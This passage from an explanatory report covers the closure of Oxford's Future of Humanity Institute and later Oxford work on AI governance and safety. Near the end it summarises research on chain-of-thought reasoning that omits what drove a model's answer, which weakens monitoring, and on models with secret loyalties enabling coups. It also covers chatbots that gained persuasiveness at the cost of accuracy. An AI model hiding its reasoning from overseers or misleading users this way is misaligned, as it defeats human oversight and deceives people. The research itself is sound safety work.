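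GovAI left the university in 2021. Sandberg writes that it wanted to escape the restrictions of the faculty's administration, while GovAI said at the time that DeepMind's offer of a senior role to Dafoe had prompted the move. The university would not allow a dual appointment, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his post. GovAI also said that it had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly to cut administrative work, and that most of its members were based elsewhere. The two accounts are compatible, since the offer explains the timing and the bureaucracy probably helps to explain why GovAI did not stay and look for another director.

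Dafoe at first helped to lead the new nonprofit while working for DeepMind, a company whose regulation it studied. When readers of GovAI's announcement asked how it would handle the conflict of interest, GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decision. It later said that it accepted no money from private companies. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list Dafoe among its senior leaders or board members.

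By the end of 2025 GovAI had 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to London to be closer to policymakers and other researchers. It also ran its first fellowship in Washington and planned to open an office there in 2026. About 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships in 2025, and it accepted fewer than one in 200. Around 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish.

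GovAI's research has become more concrete as AI has improved. In one project, GovAI staff and others asked biologists and forecasters how AI might affect the risk of an epidemic. Language models had already reached abilities the experts had not expected until after 2030. In another, GovAI's Luca Righetti built a model to turn the results of safety tests into estimates of risk. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. The expected toll would be 12,000 extra deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers arrived at similar central estimates, though all were very uncertain. The model is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions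 explicit, so a reader who thinks ten percentage points is too high can change the number and recalculate the risk.

### FHI's last four years

FHI's relations with the faculty had long been poor. Staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018. The chair declined to comment. One administrator needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and colleagues adopted "the Oxford" as a joke unit for that amount of work.

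In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. It allowed occasional exceptions, but the institute could no longer replace most of the people who left. The restrictions also affected its research. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, had an offer of philanthropic funding to expand it to the whole world. The plan included hiring outside software engineers, but the university found it too difficult to accept the money, so the expansion never happened. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence. Staff recalled that this was badly received.

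Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom considered the letter well meant but said it set the institute back administratively by about a year. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level.

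That summer, people at FHI still hoped for a new donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, planned to give large sums to longtermist projects, and staff travelled between Oxford and his base in the Bahamas. His business collapsed late in 2022, exposing a huge fraud and damaging the reputation of effective altruism and its allies.

Another scandal followed within months, over an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had written that he thought black people were more stupid than white people, and had used a racial slur to describe how most people would take the remark. In January 2023 he learned that someone was about to publish the email, so he published it himself with an apology, calling it disgusting and repudiating it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care can cause differences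 in cognitive ability, but he left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying that this was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff thought the apology insensitive.

The university suspended Bostrom during an investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues. It also refused to discuss FHI's future with the staff, because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker came to ask the AI researcher Lewis Hammond for his computer back, which is how Hammond learned that FHI was closing. The institute closed on 16 April.

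### Why did the university close it?

The university has explained very little in public. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures" for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson also acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He said that when he asked whether the email had played a part, the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, but no published document confirms the conversation.

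The stated reason is plausible. FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. The faculty's small office, used to replacing a lecturer every few decades, had to process dozens of short contracts, foreign visitors and unusual grants. Even Sandberg mentions the faculty's limited capacity when explaining why the largest grant went unspent. But if capacity was the only problem, moving FHI might have solved it. Its senior staff discussed joining a college, leaving the university or transferring to the Faculty of Physics. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and the transfer to Physics never happened. Some suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged it, though they offered no public proof.

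Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freezes were meant to throttle the institute. They knew how the restrictions affected their work but had no direct knowledge of the faculty's reasons. The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began about two years before the email became public. But the email may still have made other departments less willing to take FHI in, or the university less willing to look for a compromise.

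FHI was also partly to blame. The university rebuked FHI staff for using Gmail and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These small problems added up for the people who had to deal with them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he worked there in the early 2010s, he found that a monthly meeting with the faculty's head of administration resolved most disputes. Sandberg also concedes that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how its messages would come across and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

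More fundamentally, the two sides valued different work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. Bostrom's shielding of researchers from ordinary academic duties helped them produce such ideas but gave the faculty few reasons to defend the institute. Better manners might have prevented the breakdown in 2012. By 2020 there was probably too little trust left, and Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

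Critics outside the university objected to FHI's ideas. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had found the 1996 email, treated it and the apology as evidence that eugenics had motivated longtermism. In a paper published the month FHI closed, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they see as descendants of twentieth-century eugenics. FHI began with human enhancement, so this history matters for judging its culture. The history does not show whether advanced AI is dangerous, which depends on arguments that people with no interest in enhancement can also make. There is no public evidence that these critics influenced the university's decision.

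### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI was more conventional than FHI. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists tried to interest other academics in how to do the most good when everyone's interests count equally. The economist Eva Vivalt, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, credited her predecessor, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, with creating a community of researchers around the subject. GPI published in established journals and held 20 academic workshops. It also prepared young economists for doctoral study, and some went on to Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Its staff included Thorstad as well as defenders of longtermism, so it did not require agreement with the movement that had inspired it.

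It too relied on Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of £2,065,000 towards running costs in February 2023 and later recommended two more worth £2,395,000.

In November 2024 Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as proof that an institute of this kind could survive the faculty's bureaucracy, and suggested that other academics found its work easier to recognise. GPI's careful academic manner may have helped it last longer, but it closed at the end of July 2025. Its website gives no reason, and says only that a community of interested researchers will continue parts of the work. GPI may have lost funding, had trouble with the university or closed by its own leaders' decision, but without a statement, choosing between these explanations would be a guess.

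### Where FHI's people went

FHI's former staff had spread widely even before it closed. GovAI and Ough are the sources for the jobs given below. Dafoe's comes from the announcement GovAI made when it left Oxford.

| Person | Work at FHI | Later post | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | AI safety | Anthropic, after leading alignment work at OpenAI | November 2024 |
| Allan Dafoe | Founded GovAI | DeepMind | Joined in 2021 |
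| Jade Leung | AI governance | Chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's AI adviser | November 2025 |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance | Executive director of GovAI | Early 2026 |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk | Senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) and GovAI board member | Early 2026 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Administration | Research professor at Cambridge and GovAI board member | Early 2026 |
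| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety | Co-founder of a start-up working on safe AI | November 2024 |

Some of FHI's people took up work far from philosophy. After leaving the institute, Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of training language models to give answers that human raters prefer. Leung moved into the British government, where she helps run the body that tests advanced models.

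Ten research scholars left the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) programme in the first group, and eight of them let FHI announce their plans. According to FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, Ashwin Acharya went to a think tank on emerging technology in Washington, and Carina Prunkl stayed in Oxford at the new Institute for Ethics in AI. Cassidy Nelson remained at FHI to help lead its research on biological risks. Because of the hiring freeze, many later scholars had to look for their next job elsewhere.

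## What does Oxford do on AI risk and governance now?

Several parts of Oxford study the risks of AI, although the university no longer has an institute devoted to humanity's long-term survival. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) works on rules and standards for the most advanced systems. The Institute for Ethics in AI and the Oxford Internet Institute focus more on people's rights and corporate accountability. Computer scientists and engineers look for ways to make AI models safer.

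### The AI Governance Initiative

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which also paid for much of FHI's early work. The earliest paper in AIGI's *International AI Governance* list dates from July 2023. Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning, co-direct AIGI. Its researchers, who include Toby Ord, work on international agreements, technical tools for governance, risk management, law and finance. Allan Dafoe, who founded GovAI, was a visiting fellow in 2024.

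The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) gets part of its money from FHI's largest funder. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records a grant of £4,251,555 over four years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025. It supports students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics who do technical work that could help people govern AI. Seven doctoral students joined AIGI that autumn, according to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). The grant is much smaller than FHI's largest and has a narrower purpose, so AIGI should find it easier to spend.

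AIGI also works more closely with officials than FHI did for most of its history. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), AIGI affiliates hold senior posts at the EU's AI Office and the British government's AI institute.

### How could states check an AI agreement?

Two states that both want to limit some kind of AI might still refuse to sign a treaty because each fears the other would cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance. Ben Harack, a doctoral student affiliated with AIGI, led the project.

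The researchers deliberately chose difficult assumptions. They assumed that developers could train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors could not rely on watching only the biggest sites. They also assumed that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work. A method that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

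They reached these judgements about six possible agreements:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share specialised AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
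| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling resources is the easiest to verify because the members of a joint institution can see how it uses their contributions. Rules about computation are much harder to check from outside. A satellite photograph can show a data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather.

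Harack and colleagues concentrate on the chips, which are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. States would first build simple devices used only for verification and install them in data centres. They would also set up a shared data centre whose hardware and software both sides had inspected. If a treaty limited the size of training runs, the devices would supply evidence of what the chips had done, and the shared centre would analyse it privately. The other state would learn only whether its rival had kept to the limit. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) presents such tools as a way to make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

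This would let a state find out whether its rival was complying without learning how capable the rival's models were. It would therefore also avoid a problem shown in FHI's race model, where learning how strong a rival is can make a developer less careful.

The main weakness is that the devices can check only the data centres that contain them. A state could keep chips elsewhere, and a hidden site is more useful to a state that wants to cheat if small sites are good enough for training, as the researchers assume. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual power use or missing chips, but they would probably not find everything. States would also have to spend years building the system before they could rely on it, and AI may change a great deal in that time. The researchers are least hopeful about weapons, since few armies would let a rival inspect the software in their drones.

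### Investors and the European code

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has also studied how people outside government could influence AI companies. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) covers what investors could try to achieve and what would help them do it. It draws on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Most worked in stewardship, which means voting shares and pressing managers to change how a company behaves. Stewardship teams mostly deal with listed companies, so they have more say over a company like Microsoft or Alphabet than over a privately held developer.

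AIGI had a more direct part in European regulation. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and a code of practice explains how companies can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. AIGI's Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the working group on identifying and assessing risks, according to her AI Standards Hub profile. Others at AIGI compared a draft with the safety measures companies had already promised, which helped to show how much the code would add. Many other experts, companies and campaigners also shaped the text, so it is hard to say how it would have differed without AIGI.

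### Are 47 per cent of jobs at risk?

Long before AIGI existed, Osborne and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey wrote "The Future of Employment", which became famous for its estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. It appeared as a working paper in 2013 and in a journal in 2017, with Osborne credited as Michael Osborne.

Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations in an American government database. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose 70 they felt confident about and labelled each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then scored every occupation on nine abilities that were difficult for machines, covering dexterity, working in awkward spaces, creativity, and social skills such as persuasion and caring for people.

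A program called a Gaussian process classifier learned how the scores were related to the 70 labels. It assumes that occupations with similar scores are about equally likely to be automatable, and it gave each of the 702 occupations a probability. To test it, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and used it to predict the labels of the other half. Given one randomly chosen occupation with each label, it would rank the automatable one higher about 90 per cent of the time. This is a good result, but it shows only that the program could reproduce the researchers' opinions, including any mistakes about what computers could do.

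Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7, and 47 per cent of American workers were in such occupations. They were estimating what technology might be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, not how many workers would lose their jobs. Employers may keep people because they are cheaper than machines, the law requires it or customers prefer them. The estimate also leaves out new jobs.

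The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that automation affects tasks, and that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or dealing with people face to face. Using a survey of what individual workers do, Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. Frey and Osborne replied that this calculation also used workers' sex, age, education and pay, which have little bearing on whether a machine could do the work. In 2018 Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini of the OECD combined Frey and Osborne's original 70 labels with data on individual workers, and estimated that 14 per cent of jobs across 32 countries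 were at high risk.

The criticism about tasks is convincing, but all of these estimates rely on a 2013 judgement of what computers can do. Language models can now write, draw and hold a conversation, which weakens the assumption that creative and social work is safe from automation. Ten years after their study, Frey and Osborne concluded that generative AI had widened the scope for automation, the Oxford Martin School reported. They also expected it to make many jobs easier for people with fewer skills, who might then face more competition for work without being replaced by machines.

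American unemployment was below 4 per cent when they wrote that in 2023, so mass job losses had not followed. More recent data suggest that the first effects may fall on young people. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to that of less exposed workers. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption across the whole labour market that autumn. The two findings are compatible because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

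### Ethics and human rights

In 2019 the American financier Stephen Schwarzman gave Oxford £150 million for the humanities, including money for a new Institute for Ethics in AI. The institute launched in 2021, according to its *About the Institute*. It belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, so the faculty was evidently willing to house research on AI, even though it closed FHI three years later. Philosophers can also more easily recognise the institute's subjects as their own. Its director, Edward Harcourt, works on ethics and the philosophy of mind and argues, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Edward Harcourt*, that thinking about machines leads people to think about themselves.

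Much of the recent work at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI concerns harms that are already happening and the law that might prevent them. Its *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog* has covered sexual abuse through chatbots, the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and "ethics-washing", in which companies use moral language to improve their image. The institute held its first summit on AI and human rights on 5 October 2026.

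The next day the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI. Governments agreed to it without a vote, which suggests wide support, but such resolutions do not bind them. The resolution affirms that international law applies to the design and use of AI, and asks states to deal with harm to rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It also stresses human oversight and access to a remedy for people whose rights are harmed. Yuval Shany, a legal scholar and fellow of the Institute for Ethics in AI, analysed the resolution in the institute's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. He welcomed it but thought it fell short in several ways.

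### Holding companies to account

The Oxford Internet Institute is a department of social scientists, lawyers and computer scientists who study digital technology. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist, founded its programme on the governance of emerging technologies, where he and the lawyer Sandra Wachter have worked on discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge automated decisions.

One of their best-known ideas is the "counterfactual explanation" for decisions made by software, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed in 2017. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that the bank would have approved it if their income had been £5,000 higher. A program finds the explanation by searching for the smallest change in the person's data that leads to a different decision. The applicant gets something to act on or dispute, and the bank does not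 have to reveal how its model works. The method has limits, since several different changes may produce the same result and the smallest one may be impossible for the applicant to make.

Wachter and Mittelstadt have criticised the kind of concern that motivated FHI. In *No need to wait for the future* (2023), they argued that imagined catastrophes divert attention from bias, misinformation and environmental damage. They also wrote that AI was not on a path to surpass human intelligence, a forecast that looks much weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. But the harms they listed are still real, and people can work on them whatever they think about superintelligence.

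By October 2026 AI companies were themselves warning about extinction. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) responded in *Expert Comment* that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth. They ask what companies owe the people who pay for this technology, whereas FHI's researchers would have started by asking how likely the catastrophe was and what could prevent it.

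In *Rethinking EU AI policy*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) count tax breaks, public funding, weaker regulation, and cheap access to land, water and electricity as subsidies for AI. They argue that before granting or extending a subsidy, governments should require a company to predict measurable benefits to people's happiness, and then hold it to that prediction. They define the main sources of happiness as close relationships, the ability to do things well, and control over one's own life. A chatbot that replaces friends or flatters its users could fail on these grounds even if it broke no law.

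The proposal would give governments a practical way to influence companies that want public support. But one product's effect on happiness would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else in people's lives, and companies would have an incentive to choose flattering measures. The proposal would also do little about a rare disaster, because a system could make its users happier for years before it caused one. FHI's approach, by contrast, concentrates on the largest possible loss and offers little help to someone whom an algorithm has treated unfairly today.

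The institute also studies political influence, where these two sets of concerns overlap. In a study with the government's AI Security Institute, Kobi Hackenburg, Helen Margetts and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues. The Oxford Internet Institute reported in December 2025 that chatbots were more persuasive when they shared large amounts of information. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These findings support the 2018 forecast by FHI researchers and others that AI would help propagandists, though paid participants may listen more patiently than ordinary voters.

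### Making and measuring safer models

In January 2023 Osborne and the doctoral student Michael Cohen told a parliamentary committee that advanced AI could "kill everyone", according to Cherwell's *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*. By September 2026 Osborne was focusing on how to tell whether that danger was growing, and Osborne and Barez (2026) called in *Expert Comment* for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Fazl Barez leads AIGI's technical work and a laboratory in the Department of Engineering Science.

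In 2025 Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute and elsewhere had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models. Only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical methods to check whether differences between models might be due to chance, so a model that scores slightly better on a safety test may be no safer.

Researchers from Oxford's computer science department, the AI Security Institute and the nonprofit EleutherAI tried to make AI models safer by filtering their training data. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), they removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the data used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about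 the subject. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and their other abilities did not suffer.

This result is especially useful for open models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search engine. The experiments used small models, and a more capable one might work out some of what the filter had removed.

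In "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" (2025), Barez and colleagues studied another possible safeguard, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers often read it for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers examined 1,000 recent papers on the subject and found that about a quarter treated this text as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, which they argued it often is not. In an earlier experiment that they cite, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "A". The models then favoured "A", and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. A chain of thought can still help a monitor, since a model may need to write down its plan to carry out a difficult task, but a lack of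 visible misbehaviour in the text is poor evidence that there is none.

Mechanistic interpretability might provide better explanations of a model's behaviour, because it tries to identify the internal parts and processes that produce it. In November 2026 Barez, the doctoral student Tung-Yu Wu and colleagues published a survey of the field. They propose judging an explanation by whether it identifies the real process, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it stays consistent, whether experiments can confirm it, and whether people can understand it. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a simple one may be easy to understand because it leaves out most of what the model does. The researchers think interpretability could help people find hidden behaviour and correct what a model has learned, but they do not regard it as a solution to AI safety by itself.

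### Students and effective altruists

Oxford now teaches much of this material. Barez has taught a course on AI safety and will teach one on interpretability in early 2027, and in October 2026 the university announced a master's degree on governing AI. Students also organise their own training through the Oxford AI Safety Initiative. In its two-week bootcamp, ARBOx, people who can already program build a small language model, examine its inner workings and reproduce published research. A course like this lets students find out quickly whether they are suited to technical safety work.

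Effective altruism has a smaller presence in Oxford than it once did. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which began there, has moved to London. In 2022 Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's projects, bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near the city, for about £15 million to host conferences. It decided in 2024 to sell the house. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups and runs conferences, has long had an office in the city.

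The nonprofit Forethought, which William MacAskill helped to establish in Oxford, comes closest to continuing FHI's macrostrategy. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI systems doing research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving institutions too little time to respond. Their colleagues Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined one possible result in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. If AI could do their work, the few people controlling it might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. The paper recommends that developers check their models for secret loyalties, and that no single person or small group control the most capable ones.
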